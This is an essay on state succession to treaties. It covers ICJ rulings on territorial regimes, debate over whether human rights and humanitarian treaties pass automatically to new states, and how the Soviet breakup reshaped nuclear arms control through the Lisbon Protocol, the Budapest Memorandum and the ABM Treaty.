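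The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. It then had to decide whether the treaty bound Slovakia. Hungary argued that no rule automatically passed bilateral treaties to a successor state, and that it had never accepted Slovakia as a party. It said the treaty was only a joint investment and did not change the border. Slovakia relied on Article 34, the Convention's rule of automatic continuity, and argued that even if that rule did not apply, the treaty had created a territorial regime.

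The court left the status of Article 34 open and decided the case on Article 12. It held that Article 12 reflected customary international law, and noted that neither side disputed this. The treaty was an investment, but it also provided for a single complex of structures on specific parts of both countries' land. It moved the main international shipping lane into a new canal, which affected everyone who used that part of the Danube. One of its clauses also protected navigation for other states. The court concluded that these rights and obligations attached to the river, and found by twelve votes to three that the treaty had bound Slovakia since 1 January 1993.

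The International Court of Justice acknowledged a difficulty with this reasoning. Article 12 says that a succession does not affect territorial rights and obligations, but it does not mention the treaty that created them. This seemed to support Hungary's distinction between property rights under the treaty and the treaty itself. The court answered that the drafters chose this wording because many of the treaties that created old territorial regimes were no longer in force, and that such a treaty would bind the successor if it was still in force.

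The Commission's commentary gives more weight to a different reason, that a new state inherits the legal situation and not the treaty itself. The court therefore went further than the drafters when it made Slovakia a party to the entire treaty, including arrangements for sharing costs and profits that look much more like an ordinary contract. This was convenient, because separating the river regime from the agreement to pay for it would have been very hard. But it also means that when a treaty has an important territorial part, a new state can inherit the other clauses too.

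### Gabon and Equatorial Guinea

On 19 May 2025, the court again addressed what former colonies inherit. Gabon became independent from France in 1960 and Equatorial Guinea from Spain in 1968. In 1972, Gabonese forces occupied Mbanié, an uninhabited island of about 0.07 square kilometres that Equatorial Guinea also claimed. EJIL: Talk!'s *A Commentary on the Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands* (2025) links the dispute's later revival to the prospect of oil nearby. The two governments eventually asked the court to decide which legal titles applied to their land and maritime borders and to Mbanié and two smaller islands.

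Gabon relied on a document that it said the two presidents had signed at Bata in 1974, but it could not produce an original. The International Court of Justice assumed that the presidents had signed the document, but held that it was not a treaty. For decades after 1974, the two states had negotiated as if they had settled nothing, and neither had mentioned the document in those talks.

Both states accepted that they had inherited their land titles from France and Spain, so the court had to establish what each colonial power had held at independence. It found that the land border was the one set by a French-Spanish convention of 1900. Equatorial Guinea argued that the colonial powers had later moved the line in two places, but the court found that they had never approved the changes a joint commission proposed in 1901, some of which were wrong because the commission's chronometers had malfunctioned.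 In 1919 the two colonial governors adopted the Kie River as the eastern border, but only provisionally.

The new states therefore inherited the original line, even where it fit local life poorly. A 1993 border commission report placed part of Ebebiyin, a town that Equatorial Guinea administers, in Gabonese territory. The court added that the two states could agree to adjust the border for the sake of the people living there.

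No treaty had given Spain the islands, but the International Court of Justice found that Spain had acquired them by exercising authority there continuously and without opposition, and that France had accepted this. Equatorial Guinea inherited that title too. A successor state can therefore inherit territory that its predecessor held without a treaty.

The International Court of Justice's summary of *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025) reports that the judges were unanimous on the land border and voted thirteen to two on the islands. Judge Yusuf agreed with the results but objected to the court's use of doctrines that European powers had devised to justify colonisation. EJIL: Talk! adds that precolonial Africa hardly appears in the judgment and that the evidence came from colonial archives. These criticisms are fair, but they apply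 to the rule as much as to the judges. If a new state inherits exactly what its colonial ruler held, a court has to establish what that was, and most of the evidence will be in the ruler's files.

### What makes an obligation territorial?

The International Law Commission conceded in 1974 that neither the precedents nor the writings of jurists gave clear criteria. It was confident only that the category was narrow. Its commentary and the final text of Article 12 nevertheless suggest five tests:

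- The obligation must concern the use of territory, which includes water and airspace. A state must have let others use its territory or restricted its own use of it. The Commission saw too little evidence to include treaties that give foreign citizens private rights, such as a right to own land.
- It must attach to the land and not to the state that made the promise. An alliance fails this test.
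- It must benefit a foreign territory, a group of states or all states. If it benefits a particular territory, the right must attach to that territory as well.
- The parties must have established the regime by carrying out the treaty.
- It must not be an obligation to host a foreign military base.

A treaty is not territorial merely because it applies to a territory, since nearly all treaties do. An extradition treaty covers every town in a country, but it regulates what governments do with fugitives, not how land is used. Likewise, a guardian agreement would not become territorial just by covering the whole planet.

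The fourth test is the least certain. The Commission regarded a treaty's execution as important, but the court found a territorial regime even though Hungary never completed the Nagymaros dam and, by 1997, neither side had fully implemented the treaty for years. An obligation can also pass all five tests and still fail, because the exception preserves only what the predecessor validly granted. Nyerere raised this objection to the port lease, and Article 14 leaves it available to any new state that can show its former ruler granted more than it had the right to grant.

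## Do treaties that protect people or humanity pass automatically?

When one state replaces another, most people stay where they are, as rivers and borders do. Several United Nations bodies and some jurists have therefore argued that human rights treaties pass to a successor state automatically, as territorial regimes do. They say the rights belong to the people living in a territory, and a change of state cannot take those rights away. Some make the same claim about humanitarian treaties, which protect people in war.

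### North Korea's attempt to leave

The best-known statement of this argument came from a dispute about withdrawal, not succession. On 23 August 1997 North Korea's foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, told the UN Secretary-General that the country was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedoms such as free speech and fair trial. Two days earlier, a UN human rights sub-commission had adopted a resolution against North Korea. In the letter, printed in the United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997), Kim called the withdrawal an act of self-defence that no international rule or procedure could restrict.

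North Korea joined the Covenant in 1981 and three years later stopped cooperating with the Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the Covenant. According to the United Nations' *Human Rights Committee Chief Expresses Concern* (1997), the Committee's chair, Christine Chanet, said that no state had tried to renounce such commitments since the Covenant came into force in 1976.

In September, UN lawyers replied that North Korea could leave the Covenant only if all the parties consented. The Covenant has no withdrawal clause, but an optional protocol negotiated alongside it does, and so does the 1965 convention on racial discrimination, so the lawyers inferred that the Covenant's drafters had left the clause out on purpose. North Korea answered that it had no difficulty with the Covenant itself, and demanded that its critics declare the resolution void. The UN continued to treat North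 Korea as a party, and 38 North's *Scrutinizing North Korea’s Record on Civil and Political Rights* (2021) describes a new round of reporting under the Covenant more than twenty years later.

In *CCPR General Comment No. 26* (1997), the Human Rights Committee reached the same conclusion as the lawyers, for much the same reasons, but added a claim about succession. It stated that the rights "belong to the people living in the territory", and that once people have this protection it "devolves with territory". In the Committee's view, they keep it even if their state changes its government, breaks up or gives way to another state.

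The Committee did not need this claim to answer North Korea, which had joined the Covenant itself. A province that broke away from North Korea would not have joined. As evidence for the claim, the Committee cited only its own long-standing practice, not the practice of states.

The argument also has a gap. If people have these rights whether or not any state has promised them, a new state must respect them even if it does not inherit the treaty. If the rights depend on a promise, somebody has to explain why the promise binds a state that did not make it. The explanation for land was that a state can hand over only what it has. That explanation does not work for people, because a state does not own them and so does not hand them to a new state with conditions attached.

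Earlier practice does not fit the argument well either. Malawi's people lost the protection of the European Convention on Human Rights at independence, and the Council of Europe did not claim that they still had it.

### Bosnia's case under the Genocide Convention

Bosnia brought the question of automatic succession to the International Court of Justice in March 1993, during the Bosnian war, when it accused the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) of genocide. The court can hear a case only if both states have consented to its authority, and Bosnia relied mainly on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which lets any party bring a dispute about the convention to the court. The old Yugoslavia had ratified the convention in 1950 without reservations. Bosnia sent a notification of succession on 29 December 1992, backdated to its independence on 6 March that year.

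Much of the killing had taken place between those two dates. Bosnia argued that human rights treaties pass automatically, so it had been a party from its first day. Yugoslavia denied this and offered a series of later dates:

- Bosnia had broken the rules on self-determination when it became independent, and so had never become a party at all.
- Its notice was really an application to join as a newcomer. That would have taken effect ninety days later, on 29 March 1993, nine days after Bosnia filed its case.
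- The convention did not operate between the two states until they recognised each other in December 1995.

The International Court of Justice (1996) rejected all of these objections without deciding whether succession was automatic. Bosnia had joined the United Nations in May 1992, and the convention was open to any UN member, so how it had become independent mattered little. Bosnia was a party by the time it filed its case, whether it had become one automatically or through its notice. Even if it had filed nine days too early, it could have filed again.

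The court then held that it could consider events from the start of the conflict, because the convention had no clause limiting the court's authority to later events and neither state had made a reservation to that effect. Bosnia therefore got almost everything that automatic succession would have given it, although the court had not accepted that theory. In 2007 the court found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

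Croatia brought a similar case against Serbia. In 2008 the court held that Serbia had been a party since April 1992, because a declaration it made that month amounted to a notification of succession. Zimmermann and Devaney observe that the court avoided the question of automatic succession in both cases.

### Weeramantry's ten reasons

Judge Weeramantry agreed with the result in Bosnia's case but thought it dangerous to leave open whether the Genocide Convention passes automatically, and he gave ten reasons why it does. Several of them answer the usual case for the clean slate. States get nothing from each other under the convention, so a new state can't object, as it could to a trade treaty, that somebody else struck the bargain. In a 1951 opinion, the court wrote that states have only "a common interest" in the convention's purposes. A new state also loses no freedom that it was entitled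 to, since no government has a right to commit genocide. And the convention protects the new state's own citizens, not foreigners to whom its predecessor had made concessions.

His strongest reason is that states often break up violently, so under the clean slate rule people would lose the convention's protection "precisely at the time they need it most". The old state could prolong the gap in protection by refusing to recognise the new one.

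Weeramantry wanted to limit the exception. He had no doubt that the conventions on genocide and torture pass automatically, but he noted that some human rights treaties impose economic burdens, and left open whether all of them should pass. He also raised the comparison with territorial rights, which a state cannot take back once it has granted them, but did not rely on that comparison.

Several of Weeramantry's ten reasons prove less than he wanted. He argued, for example, that the convention's rules are also customary international law and so bind states even without a treaty. If so, killers and governments remain under the same ban on genocide when a state breaks up. But Article IX, which gives access to the court, can still lapse. Weeramantry saw that this matters because governments are usually involved in genocide and their own courts are unlikely to convict them.

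But his claim that the convention imposes no burden is weakest for Article IX. A state that accepts this article agrees that other states can sue it, which is a concession in a way that promising not to commit genocide is not. Many states have joined the convention with a reservation opting out of Article IX. It would be odd if a new state automatically owed more than those states agreed to, although one could reply that its predecessor had accepted the article in full.

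### What new states have done

The Geneva Conventions on war victims are a good test because dozens of new states had to decide what to do about them. According to Pilloud's *Reservations to the 1949 Geneva Conventions*, forty states joined between August 1957 and May 1965, bringing the total to 106. A new state could make a declaration of continuity, confirming that it had been a party since independence, or it could accede, joining as a newcomer.

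*Geneva Conventions for the protection of war victims of 12 August 1949*, the International Committee of the Red Cross's list of parties, explains that an accession takes effect after six months, while a declaration of succession reaches back to independence. A new state that accedes is therefore not a party between independence and the date its accession takes effect. It would have had no reason to leave this gap if it believed that it had inherited the conventions.

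Switzerland, the depositary, did not list a new state as a party until that state had acted. The International Law Commission found that quite a number of new states had declared continuity, some in words that acknowledged a duty to do so. Almost as many had acceded without acknowledging any duty. The Commission concluded in 1974 that the record did not show a customary rule of automatic acceptance, even for humanitarian treaties like these.

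Supporters of automatic succession have read the same record differently. At the Vienna conference in 1977, the Soviet delegate cited a letter from the Red Cross, which had found that no state had ever claimed to be released from the Geneva Conventions. This is important, but it is compatible with the Commission's finding. Many new states did not think they had already joined the treaty, even though they did not want to be free to mistreat prisoners.

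New states have continued the labour conventions much more consistently, because the International Labour Organization pressed new members to acknowledge, as they joined, that the conventions still bound them. Nearly every new member from Pakistan in 1947 onwards did so, and the conventions counted as binding from independence. Ceylon, Vietnam and Libya, however, at first promised only to consider ratifying them. The Commission declined to say whether the practice had become customary law.

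Practice since 1990 is divided too. In April 1993 Slovakia gave notice that it had succeeded to the Geneva Conventions from 1 January, the day it came into existence, and it took over Czechoslovakia's reservations (United Nations, 1993). The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia waited until October 2001 and backdated its succession to April 1992 (United Nations, *Geneva Convention Relative to the Protection of Civilian Persons*, 2024). The backdating covered the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo, although Yugoslavia had considered itself bound in those years as the continuing state. South Sudan joined the conventions as a new party, and was not a party for its first two years.

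*Revisiting State Succession to Humanitarian Treaties*, a study of the successions that followed the Cold War, finds that, with minor exceptions, the new states did not behave as if succession were automatic. Their view of the law was strongly against automatic succession, and they did not consistently keep the treaties in practice.

The human rights bodies were not entirely consistent either. In 1993 the UN Commission on Human Rights, a body of governments, encouraged successor states to confirm that they "continued to be bound" by human rights treaties. This wording suggests that they were already bound, though encouraging them to confirm it implies some doubt. In 1994 the experts who chaired the treaty monitoring bodies went further and held that successor states were bound from independence, whether or not they confirmed it.

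One international court has adopted the Human Rights Committee's argument. *European Court of Human Rights Bijelic v Montenegro and Serbia* (Brockman-Hawe, 2010) discusses a June 2009 judgment about a flat in Montenegro's capital. A woman had won a court order in 1994 to evict her former husband, but officials had never enforced it. The state union of Serbia and Montenegro ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 2004, and Montenegro left the union in 2006. The European court relied partly on General Comment 26 and held that the convention had been continuously in force for Montenegro since 2004. Montenegro was therefore responsible for failures to enforce the order even before its independence.

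This is the strongest precedent for automatic succession, because the court's authority passed to the new state along with the rights. But Montenegro wanted to be in the convention, and the Council of Europe had already agreed to treat it as a party from independence, so the court did not have to impose the convention on a state that rejected it.

Zimmermann and Devaney find it "somewhat doubtful" that a customary rule yet exists under which new states automatically inherit human rights treaties. They think treaties on the conduct of war may also pass automatically, but the record of the Geneva Conventions makes that hard to accept. Those who say new states inherit these treaties are mostly judges and independent experts. The states have usually joined, often backdating their membership, but enough have joined as newcomers to show that they thought they could choose.

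### Duties that need no succession

A new state can owe many of the same duties without inheriting any treaty, because those duties also exist under general international law. Article 5 of the 1978 Convention confirms this. The Commission copied the article from the 1969 Convention, which applies the same rule to treaties that have ended, and thought the point almost too obvious to state.

Everyone accepted that a new state was bound by existing custom. Jenks, the International Labour Organization's lawyer, thought that this conceded the whole argument for binding it to multilateral treaties too. So much of international law was now in those treaties that he saw no reason for a new state to start with a clean slate for their rules alone.

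The Commission answered that a treaty contains more than the general law it records. Its example was a clause on the compulsory adjudication of disputes, which binds only states that have agreed to it. A new state, like an older one that had stayed out of the treaty, would owe the customary duties but could not be taken to court under the clause. The table applies this distinction to four treaties.

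| Treaty | Duties a new state has anyway | What depends on joining |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Not to commit genocide | Lawsuits at the International Court of Justice under Article IX |
| Convention against Torture | Not to torture | Reports to a committee of experts, which can also investigate |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Not to enslave people or kill them arbitrarily | Regular reports to the Human Rights Committee |
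| Chemical Weapons Convention | Not to use chemical weapons | Declaring and destroying stockpiles, and admitting inspectors |

The treaty rules that become customary law are mostly prohibitions. Custom does not set up a committee, pay for inspectors or give a court power over a state that has not accepted the court's jurisdiction. The same would apply to a guardian agreement. If it banned engineered plagues, for example, the ban could become custom and bind states that never joined, but that alone would not oblige a new state to obey the guardian AI.

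The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda in the International Court of Justice, but Rwanda had opted out of Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which lets the court hear disputes under the treaty. In 2006 the court accepted that no state may commit genocide under any circumstances, but held that this did not give it the power to hear the case. Five of its judges, including Higgins and Kooijmans, urged the court in their *Joint Separate Opinion* to reconsider whether states should be able to opt out of Article IX, but states can still do so.

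### How a treaty rule becomes custom

A treaty can record an existing custom, or states can turn a new treaty rule into custom by following it more widely. The second is hard to prove. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany was bound by a method of dividing the seabed set out in a 1958 convention, which it had signed but not ratified. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1969. It required a rule general enough to serve as law for everyone, support from a wide range of states that included those with most at stake, and practice that was extensive, nearly uniform and based on a belief that the law required it. The seabed rule failed partly because the convention let its parties opt out of it. Many of the states that had used the method were parties or soon would be, so they may only have been applying the convention.

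The American jurist Richard Baxter pointed out that a treaty with nearly universal membership can leave very little evidence that its rules are custom, because only the conduct of states outside the treaty clearly shows what states believe they must do without it. Governments can provide further evidence by declaring that a rule binds everyone. The UN General Assembly did this in 1946 when it called genocide a crime under international law, two years before it adopted the Genocide Convention.

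### Can a new state object?

An established state can avoid being bound by a new customary rule if it objects clearly while the rule is forming and keeps objecting. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. A new state cannot do this for older rules, since it did not exist when they formed. In the usual view, which Jenks described as generally admitted, the new state is bound by all the existing customary rules.

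During decolonisation some jurists found this unfair. Grigory Tunkin, a leading Soviet international lawyer, argued that a new state could reject customary rules it had never accepted. But he also thought that a state accepted the basic rules when it opened normal relations with others without reservations, which nearly every new state does immediately.

The complaint has some merit. Colonial powers shaped much of the older custom and could object to rules they disliked, while their colonies could not. If a lack of consent frees a new state from its predecessor's treaties, it is not obvious why a lack of consent should not matter here.

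The main difference is that a customary rule applies to every state and doesn't depend on a promise by the predecessor. The new state also relies on custom, which requires its neighbours to respect its borders and leave its diplomats alone from its first day, even if it has no treaties. If it could choose which customs to follow, it would have to let its neighbours do the same. New states have also changed customs they disliked. In the 1960s and 1970s, they worked together at the United Nations to challenge the old rules on compensating foreign owners of nationalised property, and capital-exporting states could no longer treat those rules as settled.

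A peremptory norm is a rule that states as a whole accept as allowing no exceptions, so it binds even a state that has persistently objected to it. The International Law Commission's 2022 list includes the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery, torture and apartheid. South Africa defended apartheid for decades, but other states never accepted that its objections exempted it. Kreća rejected automatic succession as a judge in Bosnia's case and later in an article on multilateral treaties. He still held that peremptory rules bind every successor state from the beginning, whatever happens to the treaties that contain them.

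## What happened to arms control when the Soviet Union dissolved?

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it had 27,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons and was a party to most of the treaties that limited such weapons. Russia, the continuing state, asked other governments on 13 January 1992 to treat it as the party to all Soviet treaties in force. But thousands of the weapons were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and Russia could not promise to open or destroy missile silos in countries it no longer governed.

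### Where the weapons were and who could fire them

The table shows the strategic weapons, which had the range to reach the United States. The figures for Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus come from *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022), which draws on archives in the former Soviet Union and the United States. The estimate for Russia comes from *The Arms Control Obligations of the Former Soviet Union*, by the American arms control lawyers Bunn and Rhinelander.

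| State | Missiles and bombers | Strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Most of the Soviet force | About 7,700 |
| Ukraine | 176 missiles and 44 bombers | About 1,840 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 missiles and 40 bombers | About 1,410 |
| Belarus | 81 mobile missiles | 81 |

Ukraine also had about 2,600 tactical weapons, which have a shorter range. It had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world by number of warheads, and Kazakhstan had the fourth-largest.

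Neither country could fire them because, as Budjeryn explains, only the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the new Commonwealth of Independent States, had authority to launch. Soviet engineers had built the missile force as a single system, with underground cables running directly to Moscow, so nobody could simply divide it along the new borders.

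At the end of December 1991, the former republics agreed at Minsk that the Russian president would decide on any use of the nuclear weapons "in agreement with the heads of State" of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. This gave the three states a veto they had no means to enforce. In April 1992, Ukrainian officials discussed adding a "blocking button" that would let them stop a launch. The head of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems told them this could not be done without Russia's cooperation.

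### Could a new state inherit the right to nuclear weapons?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the Soviet Union, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. If each former Soviet republic had inherited the treaty on the same terms as the Soviet Union, as automatic continuity seems to require, there would have been eleven more recognised nuclear-weapon states, even without the Baltic states. That would have defeated the treaty's purpose of limiting their number.

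Bunn and Rhinelander argued that the republics other than Russia could not inherit the Soviet Union's status as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1978 Convention makes an exception where succession would be incompatible with a treaty's purpose, and they argued that this exception applied. This is one of the clearest uses of an exception that governments have rarely invoked. But the exception did not make the republics non-nuclear parties, so the treaty imposed no duties on them until they joined.

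The United States therefore needed their consent, and used diplomatic recognition to get it. On 12 December 1991, Secretary of State James Baker said that any republic seeking complete independence should join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. The European Community's recognition guidelines, issued four days later, also asked for commitments on disarmament.

Kazakhstan tried to use succession to get around the treaty. Its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, pointed out that the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb on Kazakh soil in 1949, before the treaty's cut-off date. His foreign ministry concluded that Kazakhstan was a rightful but "temporary" nuclear state. Baker answered that the treaty had no such category.

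Nazarbayev also wanted the United States to promise immediate help if anyone attacked Kazakhstan. The Americans offered only the assurances they gave to every non-nuclear party. He gave way in May 1992 while in Washington to sign an oil deal with Chevron, a few days after he had signed a collective security treaty with Russia.

### The Lisbon Protocol

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in July 1991. It required cuts of up to 40 percent in strategic nuclear arms over seven years. Neither side had ratified it when the Soviet Union dissolved, and Article 34 of the 1978 Convention continues only treaties already in force. The rules of succession therefore could not bind the new states to START I, and the governments had to negotiate.

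The United States first proposed that Russia alone ratify the treaty and then make separate arrangements with the other three. All three objected, even Belarus, which cooperated on everything else. They wanted the same standing as Russia. The Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, replied that a country about to become nuclear-free had no place in a treaty about nuclear arsenals.

The location of the missiles settled the argument, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine could refuse to admit American inspectors or obstruct the missiles' removal. A Pentagon lawyer had warned in October 1990 that a Soviet breakup would threaten START's inspection system, whatever rules of succession applied.

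On 23 May 1992, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus and the United States signed a protocol to START in Lisbon. The Federation of American Scientists published its text as *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America*. In Article I, the four former Soviet republics take on the Soviet Union's obligations under START "as successor states". Article III redefines the Soviet Union's "national territory" as the combined territory of the four. In Article V, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time".

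START required only reductions, so the United States also insisted on letters in which the three leaders guaranteed to eliminate all the nuclear weapons on their territory within seven years. The Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, added that Ukraine would take its national security interests into account in eliminating them.

The Lisbon Protocol gave Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine equal standing as successors on condition that they gave up the nuclear weapons they might have inherited. It did not settle who owned the weapons in the meantime. Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, attached a statement that the three were already non-nuclear states. Ukraine replied in a note that it had a right to nuclear weapons and was giving them up voluntarily.

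Russia's parliament ratified START in November 1992 but would not let it take effect until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belarus joined in July 1993, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (1995). Kazakhstan's parliament voted to join that December, which left Ukraine able to hold up START by itself.

### Ukraine's claim to own the weapons

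Ukraine had promised in July 1990, while it was still a Soviet republic, not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl disaster four years earlier had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Supporters of independence also saw that weapons controlled from Moscow would keep Ukraine tied to Moscow.

After independence, Ukraine's parliament claimed all Soviet military property on Ukrainian soil, and relations with Russia soon worsened over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. In early 1992 President Kravchuk stopped sending tactical nuclear weapons to Russia, saying he had no guarantee that the Russians were destroying them. He resumed the transfers in April after agreeing with Yeltsin on a way to check that the weapons were destroyed, and the last ones left by the June deadline.

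That December the foreign ministry told Western embassies that Ukraine had the same right as Russia to be a nuclear state but had chosen not to seek control of the weapons. It said Ukraine still owned everything the warheads were made of, including the uranium and plutonium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not recognise this kind of ownership, but the claim gave Ukraine grounds to ask for payment.

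Few Ukrainian politicians wanted to keep the weapons permanently. A group in parliament led by Yuri Kostenko, the environment minister, wanted to keep some, including 46 modern missiles built in Ukraine, until the country had some other form of security. Volodymyr Tolubko, a retired general and member of parliament, openly argued for a lasting nuclear deterrent, but conceded that Ukraine could maintain one only in close cooperation with Russia. The foreign ministry warned in February 1993 that keeping the weapons would violate international rules, and later that it would bring isolation and sanctions.

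Russia rejected Ukraine's claim of ownership. Yeltsin was willing to discuss payment for the uranium in the strategic warheads, but only as a gesture of goodwill. A summit in September 1993 collapsed when the Ukrainians noticed that the Russian draft required them to hand over "all" warheads. They had wanted to transfer only those covered by START, which would have left them the 46 missiles.

On 18 November 1993 Ukraine's parliament ratified START and the Lisbon Protocol but rejected Article V, the promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It offered to withdraw its reservations in return for security guarantees and compensation. The foreign minister's signature at Lisbon did not commit Ukraine to joining, because the protocol required ratification.

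### What Ukraine received

The United States had offered that summer to mediate between Ukraine and Russia, and parliament's vote made the matter urgent. On 14 January 1994, Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia for elimination. In return, according to Pifer's *The Trilateral Process*, it received security assurances, compensation for the uranium in the warheads, and American help dismantling missiles, silos and bombers.

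Russia compensated Ukraine with fuel for its nuclear power stations. The United States covered the cost by buying uranium from Soviet weapons, diluted for use in reactors. Over twenty years it paid Russia about $17 billion for some 500 tonnes. A secret annex extended Ukraine's compensation to the tactical weapons that had already left Ukraine, which Yeltsin had earlier refused to pay for. In Budjeryn's view, Ukraine had won recognition that it owned the material in the warheads. The United States had also set aside $175 million in 1992 to help with the dismantling.

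Ukraine's parliament dropped its conditions on START but still would not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It approved accession only on 16 November 1994, after the United States had agreed to put the security commitments in a separate document signed by heads of state or government. In the accession law, parliament again called Ukraine the owner of the weapons and declared that Ukraine would regard force or economic coercion by a nuclear state as "extraordinary circumstances", the treaty's phrase for events that justify withdrawal.

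Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994. The three nuclear powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use or threaten force against it, and not to put economic pressure on it. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments. Most of this repeated the United Nations Charter, the 1975 Helsinki Final Act and the assurances that every non-nuclear party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty already had. Nobody promised to defend Ukraine. The English text uses the word "assurances", while the Ukrainian and Russian texts use the word for "guarantees".

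START came into force the same day. The last warheads left Ukraine in May 1996, and Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in 2001.

### How the bargain looks after 2014 and 2022

In early 2014, Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* called the Trilateral Statement "a win-win-win outcome" to mark its twentieth anniversary. Within weeks, Russian troops were seizing Crimea. Ukraine called for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum for the first time, but Russia's foreign minister would not take part.

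President Vladimir Putin suggested in a press conference that the revolution in Kyiv might have created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. This reversed the Bolshevik argument, since Ukraine's revolution would release Russia from its promises. Hamilton had made a similar argument about France in 1793, but only for an alliance that might draw the United States into a war. A promise not to invade carries no such danger, and Ukraine was still the same state anyway.

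Many Ukrainians now regard the bargain as a betrayal. On 19 February 2022, five days before Russia's full-scale invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said in Munich that Ukraine had given up its weapons for guarantees and now had neither weapons nor security. He warned that if consultations failed again, Ukraine would have the right to doubt everything agreed in 1994. The Ukrainian outlet United24 Media's *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal* notes that Ukrainian and American experts had doubts at the time.

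The Washington Times (2023) pointed out that Ukraine never had independent command of the Soviet nuclear weapons it gave up, though it also reported some commentators' view that the country threw away a deterrent. Ukraine would have had to build its own launch controls, and it depended on Russia to maintain the warheads. Volodymyr Horbulin, who was national security adviser in 1994, later wrote that the country lacked the time and money to make the arsenal its own. Ukraine also had hyperinflation and needed help from the International Monetary Fund, in which the United States had the most influence. The Arms Control Association's review of Budjeryn's book on Ukraine, *Inheriting the Bomb*, calls disarmament "an imperative of independence".

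The criticism that Ukraine got too little in return is more convincing. It gave up its warheads permanently in exchange for promises that were only as reliable as the governments that made them. But it is hard to see how Ukraine could have got better terms. Its negotiators had asked since 1992 for a real guarantee of protection, and the Americans had refused, as they had refused Nazarbayev.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

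The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, on the reasoning that if either side could shoot down the other's missiles, the other would build more. After a 1974 amendment, the United States and the Soviet Union could each defend one site with up to 100 interceptors. Unlike START, the ABM Treaty was in force in 1991, so the rules of succession should have been more useful.

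The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was hard to apply once the Soviet Union had split into separate states. The Soviet test range was in Kazakhstan, and there were Soviet warning radars in Ukraine, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. The treaty required new radars to be on the edge of a party's own territory and banned the transfer of anti-missile equipment to other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) explains that these facilities would have broken the rules if Russia alone had replaced the Soviet Union. But if every former republic had inherited the treaty in full, each could have claimed its own defended site with 100 interceptors.

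In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus signed a memorandum to settle how the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would apply after the Soviet Union dissolved. The four former republics would share the Soviet Union's single missile defense site, and the treaty would treat their combined territory as one country. Russia could keep using the radars in Latvia and Azerbaijan if those states agreed.

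The Clinton administration at first said that the memorandum only carried out the existing Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and did not need the Senate's approval. Many senators disagreed, and they would consent to changes in another treaty, on conventional forces in Europe, only if the president promised to submit the memorandum. Opponents wanted a national missile defence, and some feared that Russia and its neighbours could outvote the United States four to one on amendments. In a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Ballistic Missiles* (2000), Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee, called the coming vote a referendum on the ABM Treaty itself, and said that the treaty had "expired when our treaty partner, the Soviet Union, ceased to exist". Clinton never submitted the memorandum, and it never came into force.

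Rivkin and Casey (2000), in *Six Reasons Why Arms Control Advocates Are Wrong*, set out the legal case for Helms's view. They argued that a treaty between two states ends when one of them disappears, unless another state continues its legal personality and can perform all its obligations. In their view, Russia had lost too much of the Soviet Union's territory to be the same state, and could not perform the treaty alone. The American government's official list still had the treaty under "Soviet Union", with a note that its status was under review. The 1997 memorandum would also have been unnecessary if succession had been automatic.

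Their article responded to the Lawyers Alliance for World Security, a group of arms control lawyers, which had argued a month earlier that the treaty survived because the United States had accepted Russia as a party in 1992, and because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had become parties in 1993. The group relied on Baker, who had said after meeting Yeltsin in January 1992 that "the United States remains committed to the ABM Treaty". Rivkin and Casey dismissed his statement as a negotiating position.

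They were right that the treaty needed adjusting. Clinton had written that neither recognising Russia alone nor recognising all the republics would fully preserve the original bargain. But their claim that Russia was a new state is weak. Other states have kept their treaties after losing larger shares of their population, and the United States had accepted Russia in the Soviet Union's place under the Non-Proliferation Treaty without a new agreement. The memorandum also does not prove that the treaty had lapsed, because governments often sign agreements to remove doubt.

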